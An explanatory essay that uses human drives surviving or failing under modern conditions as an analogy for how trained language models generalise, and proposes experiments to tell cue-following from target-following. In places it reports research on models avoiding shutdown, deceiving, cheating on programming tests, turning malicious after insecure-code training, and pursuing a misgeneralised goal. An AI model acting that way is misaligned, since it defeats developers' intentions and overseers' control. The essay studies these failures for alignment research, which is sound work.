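# Testing on AI models what made some human drives survive modern life

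## Which human drives still work in modern life, and what might explain it

A drive is a motivation that people have without being taught, such as hunger, sexual desire, or the wish for other people's respect. It is one kind of disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Human drives took shape mostly while people lived in small bands of foragers, and they spread because people who had them left more descendants. Now food is cheap in much of the world, contraception works, and most people in a city are strangers to one another. Some drives still do roughly what they did for foragers, while others no longer serve their old purpose.

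Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often use this history as an analogy. Training shapes a model somewhat as natural selection shaped people, though the two processes differ in many ways. The model then meets situations that its training did not contain, a change called a distribution shift. Researchers usually conclude that an AI system may drop its developers' aims once its circumstances change, much as people invented the condom even though natural selection favoured reproduction. But if some human drives survived the shift, developers might be able to copy whatever preserved them. Researchers can look for that cause by retraining a model with one part of its training changed, which is impossible with human evolution.

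### Five drives and two questions

Saying that a drive has survived can mean that people still feel it and act on it as strongly as before, or that acting on it still has the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Biologists call that effect the drive's function.

People want sweet things as much as ever, but in rich countries this drive no longer serves its original function well. For foragers, sweetness marked ripe fruit and honey, which held a lot of energy when energy was often scarce. Most people in rich countries can now get more energy than they need, and extra sugar harms their teeth and metabolism. Artificial sweeteners also satisfy the taste for sugar while supplying almost no energy. Sweetness is a surface cue, an easily detected feature that used to accompany what mattered, in this case energy, but is not part of it.

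Sexual attraction looks similar. People still feel desire and compete for partners, but contraception and monogamy have removed much of the connection between these drives and having children. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) studied a representative sample of men from one industrial society and used how often they had sex to estimate their potential fertility, roughly the number of children they might have fathered without contraception. Social status accounted for as much as 62% of the variance in that estimate but had no correlation with the men's actual reproductive success. In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Kanazawa also found that wealthy men in a large American sample had more partners and more sex than poor men, but no more children.

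Treating childhood housemates as kin is a less familiar but more instructive case. Helping a close relative spreads copies of one's own genes, and having children with one tends to produce unhealthy offspring, so selection should favour people who can tell who their relatives are. But nobody can see relatedness directly. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that a child also could not learn from experience which local signs predict it, because the child would already need to know who the relatives were to check. They conclude that the cues must be built in, and propose two for siblings: seeing one's own mother care for the other child as a newborn, and how many years the two children live together while growing up.

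Lieberman and colleagues' surveys of more than 600 people fit the proposal. Among younger siblings, who cannot have seen their older siblings as newborns, years of shared residence predicted both how much they helped a sibling and how disgusted they were at the thought of sex with that sibling. Older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby scored high on both, and years of shared residence made no further difference. Participants' beliefs about their actual relatedness mattered much less. Shared residence predicted help and aversion even when they thought a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. The data are correlational, and the researchers allow that some unknown cue closely tied to these two cues could explain the results.

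In 1891 the philosopher and sociologist Edward Westermarck argued that people who live closely together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to each other. If living together is the cue, the aversion should also appear between unrelated children who grow up together. Customs in two societies came close to testing this. In northern Taiwan, many families adopted a baby girl and raised her as their son's future wife, a custom that anthropologists call minor marriage. *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* reports on more than 20,000 marriages that Wolf reconstructed from household registers. Wives adopted early had 40% fewer children than women who met their husbands as adults, and three times the chance of divorce. The birth rate rose with the wife's age at adoption, from about 185 births per thousand years of marriage for those who arrived before their first birthday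 to 238 for those who arrived at four and 265 for those who arrived at ten.

Adoption might explain some of this, since the girls may have suffered from it or resented a favoured foster-brother. All these wives were adoptees, so the age gradient counts against adoption as the whole explanation, but girls who came earlier also spent longer in whatever bad conditions the household had. Shor and Simchai (2009) also point out in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, which is hard to reconcile with outright aversion.

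The second natural experiment comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, collective farms where until the 1980s most children of the same age slept, ate and washed together in a communal house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who grew up this way and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. None of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. Writers cited this for decades as proof of Westermarck's idea, but marriage records are a poor measure of desire. When Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim, 53% recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer they had grown up with, 43% recalled indifference, and only two women described anything like aversion. Many said the community had frowned on such relationships and that they had not wanted to harm the group.

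These interviews also have weaknesses. They rely on memory and did not measure how attracted the same people were to outsiders. Shor (2015) concedes the second point in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, and describes two results that count against the classic account. A reanalysis by John Hartung found that Shepher's marriage rates were close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available. A 2012 survey of 49 participants by Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that the longer men had lived with female peers, the less attracted they were to them, while women were more attracted to male peers they had lived with longer. The fairest reading is probably that of Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011), whose review of the field concluded that early association weakens sexual desire without abolishing it, and that the evidence is fairly weak. So childhood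 closeness does seem to act as a cue for kinship, but a weaker one than the textbooks claimed. It still works well in ordinary families because siblings still tend to grow up together, but it fails where a custom has separated childhood closeness from actual kinship.

Parental care is harder to judge. People in industrial societies have fewer children and invest more in each one. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a review of the biology, attributes this pattern to parents trying to secure their children's long-term success. The review also cites contrary research suggesting that having many children and investing less in each might leave more descendants. Parents' care for the children they already have therefore remains strong and effective, but they are less ready to have another. Custom could also influence the drive. Mothers in northern Taiwan gave away their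 infant daughters to make room for a son's future wife. According to the Science News article *Mother and Child Disunion*, a woman may have needed a daughter-in-law she had raised herself as an ally in a household where her husband controlled the resources and his parents lived with them.

The last drive is the desire for status, and few drives are stronger. In *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone, as distinct from power, money or belonging. Their review of the psychological literature found that status matters to people of different cultures, ages, genders and personalities, and that people's self-esteem and health appear to depend on it.

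The drive for status often no longer serves its reproductive function. von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies*, pooled studies of foragers, herders and farmers, and found that high-status men had more children. It made no significant difference whether status came from hunting, land, livestock or something else. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, a review, cites a similar pattern in some 15,000 men's wills from England between the 16th and 20th centuries, in which the wealthiest left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. With industrialisation, the relationship turned negative in much of the world. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found that among 409,629 British people, genetic scores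 that predict higher earnings and more education also predict fewer children.

Income and schooling are not the same as respect, and *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that the link between wealth and fertility was never universal, even outside industrial societies. Still, the drive for respect, which people most often cite as a success, seems to have lost its reproductive benefit, much as the taste for sugar lost its nutritional benefit.

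### Does the wish for status follow a concept?

Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* makes the case for counting status as a success. It argues against one explanation of why people do not care about spreading their genes. According to that explanation, evolution can build in preferences only for things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or a pretty face. It cannot build in a desire for something as abstract as genetic fitness, so it has to use stand-ins, which fail as soon as conditions change.

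Tyre replies that status is also abstract, and people pursue it anyway. Its markers vary from one circle to another, and can include money, technical skill or military success. People plan careers over decades to win kinds of prestige that no forager could have imagined. They also compete for reputation on internet forums where members never see one another's faces, so the drive can hardly be a taste for certain looks or tones of voice. Male sexual preference, by contrast, seems tied to visible features that once indicated health and fertility, such as long legs and unwrinkled skin. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile does not find her less attractive.

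Tyre later called the post badly written and restated it more narrowly. In the narrower version, evolution still failed to make people want what it selected for, but one explanation of that failure is incomplete, because natural selection did produce creatures that apply their full intelligence to an abstract goal. This does not show that aligning AI is easy.

The contrast between status and sex is less sharp than Tyre suggests. A commenter on Tyre's post pointed out that people also plan for years around marriage and children, and work on their appearance with a partner's taste in mind. Both drives involve long-range planning and a rich model of the world. Status would stand apart if a single purpose lay behind all the different things people do for it, but the commenter doubted that most people have one. They may have a loose collection of motives that happen to push them in similar directions.

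Steven Byrnes, who researches which social motives are innate, thinks the innate part is simpler than a concept. *Social status part 2/2* proposes that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, but no innate drive to lead or to imitate the successful. In his account, learning explains the rest, as when a child finds out what brings admiration in a given school or town and comes to want those things.

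In the later *Social drives 2*, Byrnes treats the wish to feel admired as part of a broader mechanism called Approval Reward. It makes a person feel pleasure when someone else, especially a friend or someone they look up to, has a good feeling while thinking about or dealing with them, and displeasure when the feeling is bad. The response spreads from face-to-face encounters to situations with a similar meaning, such as being praised online or merely imagining what a friend would say. Teenagers can therefore come to care intensely about baggy jeans because the people they admire like baggy jeans, and whole groups can end up competing over nearly arbitrary things. On this account, someone may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and, by dinner, want to be a film star, without having any idea that connects the two.

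Much of this is conjecture about the brain. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified some of the cell groups the theory needs. But the disagreement with Tyre could be tested in cases where people feel liked without gaining actual standing among others. If people want status itself, praise they know to be empty should lose its appeal, but if they want the feeling of being liked, a sufficiently warm imitation might satisfy them. Byrnes raises the possibility that people will become addicted to flattering digital friends. Such friends would then satisfy the wish for status without providing any, much as an artificial sweetener satisfies a taste for sugar.

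### Dynomight's guesses

Tyre's post prompted the blogger Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, to try the same exercise on a longer list of drives. Dynomight took seven sub-goals from a 2010 psychological model that ties human goals to reproduction, and scored each from 0 to 10, where 10 means people pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did. Status got 10, basic physical needs 9.5, self-protection 9, finding a mate 8, keeping a mate 8, parenting 7, and having friends and family 6. The average is 8.2. Dynomight says he "made up some numbers" and expects other people's numbers to differ.

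The reasons behind the scores are more useful than their average. Physical needs lose half a point because people avoid starving but eat badly. Friendship scores lowest because most adults could make more friends with moderate effort but don't, perhaps because they turn to television and other substitutes instead. Parenting gets as much as 7 despite falling birth rates because people who want children go to great lengths to have them, such as freezing eggs, undergoing fertility treatment, or adopting at great cost.

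All seven scores measure how strongly people pursue something, so a high average doesn't show whether the pursuit still leads to descendants. Dynomight acknowledges this and offers two readings. The first is that natural selection failed, since people care about the sub-goals but hardly at all about spreading their genes, which the sub-goals were meant to achieve. A man who wanted to spread his genes today would forget about careers and friendships and donate sperm, but almost nobody wants to do that. One Dutch man donated so often that he may have a thousand children. The second reading is that things could have gone far worse, since birth control might have ended births altogether, yet people still have children, very deliberately.

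### Three candidate explanations

The cases suggest three reasons why some drives might keep working when conditions change while others stop.

Whether a drive still works may depend on what it responds to. A drive that responds to a cue goes wrong whenever the cue stops indicating the thing it stood for, as with the taste for sugar, attraction to youthful features and the treatment of childhood housemates as kin. A drive that responds to something more abstract, such as standing in other people's eyes, can attach to it again in new surroundings. But the kin example suggests that relying on a cue is not always a flaw, because the cue may be the only detectable sign of the target. Some cues also stay reliable for a very long time, as growing up together has as a sign of kinship.

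**Varied formative conditions may explain why some drives still work.** Sweetness went with energy almost everywhere that foragers lived, so a simple taste for it was enough. The marks of status differed between groups and changed within a lifetime, so someone born with a fixed admiration for good hunters would have done badly among people who respected the owners of cattle. This variety may have caused the drive to attach to the concept of status rather than to any particular mark of it. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that higher status went with having more children however a society measured status, which fits this explanation because status itself was the only constant across those societies. The evidence is indirect, however. It comes from recent societies and shows only that different kinds of status were worth having, not how the drive came to track them all.

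Some drives may still work because modern life gives people feedback on them. A person who tells a joke learns within a second whether it worked, and over the years thousands of these small rewards and rebuffs can keep the desire for approval directed at whatever earns approval now. Parents get similar feedback when a child cries or stops crying. Sugar gives pleasure at once, but the damage comes decades later. Contraception leaves the pleasure of sex intact, and people feel nothing to signal that reproduction is missing.

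Feedback in this sense has to be more than information. Participants who knew that a sibling was adopted had the relevant fact, but the cue of shared residence still predicted how they felt. The man in Tyre's example who learns that a woman is infertile also has the relevant fact. A correction only helps if it reaches the part of the mind that produces the desire. Natural selection also provides feedback, and the genetic scores of Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui indicate that it continues in modern populations, but it works over generations, too slowly to guide anyone now alive.

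The human cases cannot distinguish between these explanations. Status scores high on all three factors, because its object is abstract, its markers are varied, and people receive approval and disapproval all day long, while the taste for sugar scores low on all three. With only a handful of drives, each shaped once, any one of the explanations can be made to fit.

### Choosing the target afterwards, and the part culture plays

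Tyre raises a more basic objection to the whole comparison in a footnote to the original post. The desire for status may seem well aimed only because observers look at what modern humans pursue and call that status. For example, they could describe working late as seeking status at the office, and going out with friends instead as seeking status among friends.

The drive for sugar can be redescribed in the same way. If it is a desire for sweetness rather than for needed energy, it still works perfectly in modern life, since people recognise sweetness in gummy bears and soft drinks that no forager ever saw. A commenter on Tyre's post makes a related point. Grooming is a mark of status among some primates, but learning this did not make the commenter want to be groomed. The term "human status" may just describe whatever human genes and upbringing lead people to want, so it would have meant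 something else if the genes had been a little different.

Dynomight offers a partial remedy, which is to count only goals that had a durable link with reproduction in ancestral conditions. Avoiding starvation qualifies, but watching short videos on a phone does not, even though people are extremely good at it. A drive that stayed on a qualifying goal counts as a success, but failures are harder to interpret. People may fail to pursue a goal only because it never mattered enough for selection to act on.

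Status passes this test, given the results from the 33 societies. Anderson and colleagues define it by respect and voluntary deference, which also helps because researchers can measure both without first looking at what people strive for. The drive for status still works if its target is respect, but it has largely stopped working if its target is having children. Both targets are reasonable, so researchers have to say which one they are using, preferably before looking at the results.

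Culture, rather than the drives themselves, might also explain some of the apparent successes. Dynomight suspects that people still have children in large part because their parents raised them to value it, and that someone who grew up where babies were considered gauche would want them less. With status, the drive may instead shape the culture. Schools, armies and companies hand out grades, ranks and titles because people respond to them. If societies keep creating new objects for an old desire, the desire will seem to generalise well, even though much of the adapting has happened in society rather than in the desire.

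It is also hard to find a human population in which culture stays constant while everything else varies. For a long time, the kibbutz seemed to be one. Shepher believed that parents there were happy to see peers marry, and that only biology could therefore explain why they did not. But one woman whom Shor and Simchai interviewed had dated a former classmate in her twenties, and she remembered other people from the kibbutz asking her whether it was incest.

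## Turning the human contrast into hypotheses about a trained model

Developers can test the three explanations on a language model by training two copies from the same starting point, with one part of the training different between them, and giving both the same test. They first have to restate each explanation as something they can vary in training, and say what result would count against it.

### How training gives a model its dispositions

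A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units that together produce text piece by piece. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine what text the model produces, and training adjusts these weights in many small steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train models in stages.

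Pretraining uses by far the most data. The model predicts how documents continue, and each error leads to a small change in the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the result is a base model. Nobody has yet taught it to be helpful or honest, but it has learned a great deal about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about two colleagues who want the same job. To continue it well, a model has to represent what each colleague wants and believes.

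Some developers finish pretraining with midtraining, a shorter run on higher-quality data and longer documents. Researchers can also use midtraining to add documents that describe how an AI system should behave. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Because only the model's own responses are scored, a habit that never appears in them can't be rewarded.

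A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. A user can correct the model during a conversation, but the correction does not carry over to the next user's copy. People keep learning all their lives, so a model in ordinary use gets less of the feedback that may keep correcting some human drives. Developers can provide more by training the model further.

### Three hypotheses

The intended target is what developers wanted training to make the model care about or do. A training set is ambiguous if following the surface cue always gives the same answer as following the target. In a disambiguating example, the two give different answers.

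The cue hypothesis is that if a cue and its target always occur together in training, the learned disposition will follow the cue when the two later occur separately. Such training data don't favor the target over the cue, and the cue is usually easier to detect.

The variety hypothesis predicts that a disposition learned across varied contexts will keep following the target in new ones. A context is the setting of a task, including its domain, format, tools, language and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

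The feedback hypothesis is that continued feedback preserves whatever it rewards, which may be the cue rather than the benefit it signals. Sugar, for example, rewards the taste for sweetness whether or not the eater needs the energy.

| Human explanation | What the experimenter sets | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive attached to a cue, as with sweetness | Whether any training example separates cue from target | After ambiguous training, the model follows the cue once the two separate | The model follows the target, although no training example separated them |
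| The drive formed in varied conditions, as the wish for status may have | The number of training contexts, with the same number of examples and the same link between cue and target | Models trained in more contexts follow the target more often in a new one | Models trained in many contexts do no better than models trained in one |
| Life still supplies feedback | Whether later training rewards the target, the cue or neither | Whichever behaviour later training rewards lasts, and the other fades | What later training rewards makes no difference to which behaviour lasts |

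A test of the variety hypothesis is confounded if the new contexts also bring in examples where the cue is missing or misleading. If the model then follows the target, the cause may be those examples rather than the variety. A clean test keeps the cue tied to the target in every context and changes only the rest of the setting. The hypothesis could well fail this test, because there is no obvious reason for a model to stop relying on a cue that works equally well in medicine, law and engineering.

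The choice of contexts matters as well as their number. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to mention goblins in its answers. The researchers trained a separate copy under each of several system prompts and tested every copy under the others. The habit spread much further with some training prompts than with others. Anyone who compares one context with five should therefore repeat the comparison with different sets of contexts, because otherwise a single unusual prompt could produce the whole effect.

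### Three possible outcomes after a shift

When cue and target separate, the model may follow the target, follow the cue, or lose the disposition, in which case neither predicts what it does. Most human cases in which a drive stopped serving its function resemble cue-following, since people still want sweets and feel desire. A trained model might instead stop showing the behaviour outside the situations in which it learned it.

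Researchers need to look at each training run separately, because an average score can hide differences between runs. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured whether language models classify sentences by a grammatical feature or by a superficial one. They tested each model on sentences where the two features disagreed, and correlated its answers with the grammatically correct ones. A score of 1 means that the model always followed the grammatical feature, −1 that it always followed the superficial one, and 0 that it did neither consistently. But an average of 0 could also come from half the runs following one feature and half the other.

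These tests also need to check that a model can recognise the target, because a model that cannot looks the same as one that recognises it and follows something else. Before comparing preferences, Warstadt and colleagues trained each model on tasks that involved only one of the features, and excluded cases where it still could not learn the feature.

### An example: honesty taught only in medical chats

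Suppose developers want a model to be honest about how well the evidence supports a claim, but they teach this only in medical chats, and every training question happens to be about a treatment with weak evidence. The honest answer is then always cautious, with phrases such as "it is not certain that". Here, honesty about the evidence is the target and cautious wording is the cue.

After training, a programmer shows the model code with an obvious error and asks whether it will run, clearly hoping for a yes. A model that follows the target says the code will fail. One that follows the cue says it may or may not run, depending on various factors. If the disposition has disappeared, the model may just say yes. The developers should also ask the model to find the error in a neutral setting, since a model that cannot find it is mistaken rather than dishonest.

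To test the cue hypothesis, the developers train a second copy, replacing a few of the chats with questions about well-established treatments, where the honest answer is a plain yes. The hypothesis predicts that the first copy will hedge about the broken code and that the second will hedge less. It also predicts that the first copy will hedge about well-established treatments, even though the domain is familiar. If the first copy hedges only about code, the change of domain is causing at least part of the hedging.

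To test the variety hypothesis, researchers train one copy of the model on the same number of examples as the other, but spread them over medicine, law, engineering and schoolwork. In every example, the honest answer is a cautious one. The researchers then test both copies in a domain neither has seen, perhaps personal finance. If the hypothesis is right, the copy with the mixed training will give more plain answers when plain answers are the honest ones. If both copies hedge equally, variety alone has not helped.

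Testing the feedback hypothesis requires a further round of training. Starting from the same medical model, the developers do three reinforcement learning runs on programming questions. The first rewards accurate statements about the evidence, the second rewards answers that sound careful, and the third rewards only code that works. Honesty should survive best in the first run. In the second, the model should learn to hedge more consistently, even though it gets as much feedback as in the first. If honesty survived equally well in all three, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

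OpenAI researchers have run an experiment close to the medical part of this example. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. A comparison model trained on ordinary data instead, with the same amount of computing. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. The evaluations included tests of deception and of cheating on impossible programming tasks.

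This is good evidence that behaviour learned in one domain can persist outside it. It doesn't settle the cue question, because the researchers did not build an ambiguous training set. They wanted difficult conversations, with competing values or uncertain facts, and simple caution was probably the wrong answer in many of them. They also looked for signs that a related model, trained on beneficial behaviour in many domains, was merely hedging. Its largest gains on health evaluations came in areas such as factual accuracy and avoiding errors, which more caution alone would not explain.

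### Why the human record cannot decide

A little algebra shows why comparing status with sugar cannot separate the three explanations. Suppose that how well a drive survives is

$$S = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 if the drive has an abstract object, formed in varied conditions and still gets useful feedback, and 0 if not. All three are 1 for status and 0 for sugar, so the difference between the two drives reveals only the sum $b_1+b_2+b_3$. One factor could be doing all the work, and more drives with the same pattern would not help.

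Three yes-or-no factors make eight combinations, and the clearest human cases cover two of them. Parental care might cover another, because parents get constant feedback from their children, but it is a single case and people disagree about whether it still serves its function. An experimenter can train several models for each combination.

There may be explanations beyond these three. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre suggests that a concept of status may have been more useful to foragers than a concept of genetic fitness, or that it may have been easier to encode in a human. In a model, the second possibility would mean that some targets are easier to learn than others, whatever the training contexts or feedback, so experimenters need to try more than one target.

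An experiment can also define the target in advance. A commenter on Tyre's post had not seen anyone define status precisely enough to check whether people's motives aim at it. Before training, developers can write down that the target is honesty about the evidence and decide how to score each test answer. If the model then hedges everywhere, they can't reinterpret the target as caution.

### Does it matter that evolution works through learning?

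Evolution and AI training differ in ways that might make the human cases a poor guide. *Scheming AIs* (2023) mentions two of them. Natural selection acts on genomes, which build brains that then learn values, and culture also does some of the selecting. A closer comparison to AI training would be evolution selecting directly between whole human brains that could already represent every goal in question.

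Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasizes this difference. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope points out that evolution shaped people's reward systems and ways of learning, then left each person to learn from scratch. Assuming a conservative two brain updates per second, a person goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one. AI training instead changes the network that produces the behaviour, and developers can intervene at any time.

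In Pope's view, a modern city-dweller is the result of a new training run in a new environment, rather than a forager whom evolution trained in one place and deployed in another. Comparing city-dwellers with foragers therefore provides little evidence about how a model that has finished training will handle unfamiliar inputs.

This is right about much of what people want, but it fits some drives better than others. If people learn from those around them which things earn admiration, as Byrnes proposes, then someone who grows up in a city learns how to seek status in a city, and nothing learned on the savannah has to generalise. Babies, however, are born liking sweetness, so that part of the reward system did take shape in one environment and now operates in another. Status, the favourite example of a drive that survived, may therefore be weaker evidence than sweetness about how a finished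 model will generalise.

Researchers can test how much the distinction matters. Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. It corresponds roughly to an inborn taste. Researchers could train a reward model on the medical chats in which honesty always sounds cautious, freeze it, and use it to train a fresh language model on programming questions. That would copy Pope's picture of modern humans, with an old reward system and a new learner in new surroundings. They would also test programming questions on a model that was trained on the medical chats but not on programming. If the fresh model hedges and the medically trained one does not, people's trouble with sugar is a warning about reusing old reward models and weaker evidence about finished models in new settings.

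Simulations could go further and let the reward system evolve. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how evolution gradually changes the reward function that individuals learn from, with no clear point at which it settles. The paper also shows that researchers can define a fixed reward in a simulation that always agrees with the ability to survive and reproduce. A study could run both versions in the same changing world and compare how far the learners drift from reproduction. The three hypotheses don't depend on Pope being wrong, because although human history suggested them, an experiment on models tests them directly.

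### What did evolution select for?

Kaj Sotala objects to a different step, the common claim that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness and that humans then pursued other things. He argues that fitness was never what evolution selected for. If a breeder lets only the palest moths reproduce, genes for pale wings gain in fitness, but the breeder is selecting for pale wings, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favours them. Natural selection works the same way without a breeder. Birds in sooty English cities ate the pale peppered moths and left the dark ones, and the pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

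On this view, selection gave people many particular desires, such as those for sex, children and companionship, and people still have them. Sotala thinks contraception changed less than the usual story implies. Forager parents could also limit their families by infanticide or neglect, so desire for sex alone never guaranteed surviving children. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. Sotala suggests that if developers consistently reward one thing, a model may retain that aim better than people have retained any single aim.

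One reply is that an abstract desire can lead to very different actions when circumstances change. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death existed long before they led anyone to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood the motive, even if not the methods. He accepts that behaviour may drift when conditions change, and rejects only the stronger claim that human history predicts a catastrophic change.

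*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also observes that people who argue from evolution have to ask readers to imagine that evolution has a goal. They can then treat evolution as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and argue that AI systems won't want to reduce their loss, just as humans don't want to maximise fitness. Nobody has to imagine a model's loss function, because its developers wrote it.

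That removes some of the confusion but leaves the central question open. Training rewarded honesty and cautious wording equally in the medical chats, so we can't tell which of the two the model learned from knowing what was rewarded. Sotala's point about consistency is easier to test. Developers could reward accurate answers throughout one run, and in another alternate between rewarding accuracy and rewarding agreement with the user, as the moths' surroundings switched between pale and dark. If the model from the steady run stays accurate much longer than the other in later training, consistency gives developers an advantage that evolution didn't have.

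### Models start with human concepts

No forager had a concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model, by contrast, has read millions of descriptions of honest and dishonest people before anyone trains it to be honest. This could undermine the cue hypothesis, since the abstract target, honesty, may already be as easy for the model to use as the cue.

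Warstadt and colleagues tested this directly, though with grammar rather than values. They pretrained small versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned every model on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every sentence labeled "yes" had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", so either feature was enough to predict the label.

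Most of the models could recognise both grammatical and superficial features after fairly little pretraining, but they still tended to use the superficial ones. Only the published model used grammatical features with any regularity, and even it often used superficial ones. A few disambiguating examples made the models much more likely to use grammar, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them. The models pretrained on 1 billion words began to switch when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples were disambiguating, while those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on only 1 million words never fully switched.

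Having a concept is not enough to make a model use it. But the cue hypothesis is also false as a general law, because the published model sometimes did not use a perfectly reliable cue. Current models were trained on far more text than RoBERTa, which should further favour the abstract feature, although honesty is much harder to define than the form of a verb.

Marks and colleagues explain why a model might pick up a concept of character especially easily. They propose that each training example is evidence about what sort of person would answer that way. A model that learns to put security flaws into code without being asked may then become malicious elsewhere, because malicious people are more likely to write such code. Training on the same answers doesn't have this broad effect when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. On this account, candid medical answers might teach a model to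 be an honest character, who would also tell the programmer about the error. They might equally teach it to be a nervous doctor who never commits to anything. The result would depend on which character fits the examples better. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains.

Pretraining can supply dispositions as well as concepts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to avoid a shutdown. The base model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time when trained on ordinary internet text, 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and 9% when they instead added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up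 about 1% of the data. Those documents covered the same kinds of scenario as the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

An experimenter who starts from a ready-made base model therefore has to measure how honest it already is before the medical chats begin. Even with that measurement, it is hard to predict how the model will behave afterwards. Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same fine-tuning and then gave them a system prompt asking for good behaviour. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, which had been the worst before fine-tuning, also ended up safer than the model trained on ordinary text.

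## Testing whether a model learned the goal or a cue that came with it

The cue hypothesis is the easiest of the three to test, because experimenters can choose the cue and decide how often it accompanies the target.

### A paired test

Suppose a company wants a model to forward a customer's complaint to a human if it describes a danger, such as a smoking battery, and to answer every other complaint itself. The experimenter pairs the target, danger, with a cue that is easy to detect but irrelevant to the right answer, such as capital letters, a formatting tag, or the position of the right answer in a list. If the cue is capital letters, the experimenter trains the model on an ambiguous set of complaints in which all those about dangers are in capitals and all the others are in ordinary type.

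For the test, the experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue. The same complaint about a late parcel appears once in capitals and once in ordinary type, and the measure is

$$\text{cue effect} = \text{forwarding rate with capitals} - \text{forwarding rate without capitals}.$$

Any difference between the model's responses to the two versions in a pair must come from the capitals, but training may not have taught the model to respond to them. Capitals look urgent, so the model might have reacted to them anyway. To check, the experimenter gives the same pairs to the model as it was before training and to a copy trained on the same complaints in ordinary type.

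At least four rules fit the training set perfectly. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to test the model on both complaints about late parcels and ordinary-type complaints about dangers.

| Rule the model may have learned | Danger, ordinary type | Late parcel, capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dangers | Forwards | Answers itself |
| Forward capitals | Answers itself | Forwards |
| Forward only dangers in capitals | Answers itself | Answers itself |
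| Forward anything with either feature | Forwards | Forwards |

This design doesn't work for some cues. The cautious wording in the medical chats appears in the model's answer, not the prompt, so the experimenter can't add or remove it and has to vary the question instead.

### Why ambiguous training leaves the goal open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. Let $U$ be the objective that training rewards, $\tilde U$ some other objective, and $S$ the set of distributions from which the developers draw training situations. A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for how the model responds. The training environment is ambiguous between the two objectives if

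$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

Exactly the same policies do best under both objectives in every kind of situation that training includes. In the example, $U$ rewards forwarding dangers and $\tilde U$ rewards forwarding capitals.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this can produce a model that pursues the wrong goal. They assume that the objectives diverge substantially, meaning that in some possible situations every policy that is best by $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. If a training method might return any model that performs optimally in training, it might return one that pursues $\tilde U$ once the situations change. A model that forwards whatever is in capitals makes no mistakes in training, so its scores give the method no grounds for rejecting it, even after a million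 more complaints of the same kind.

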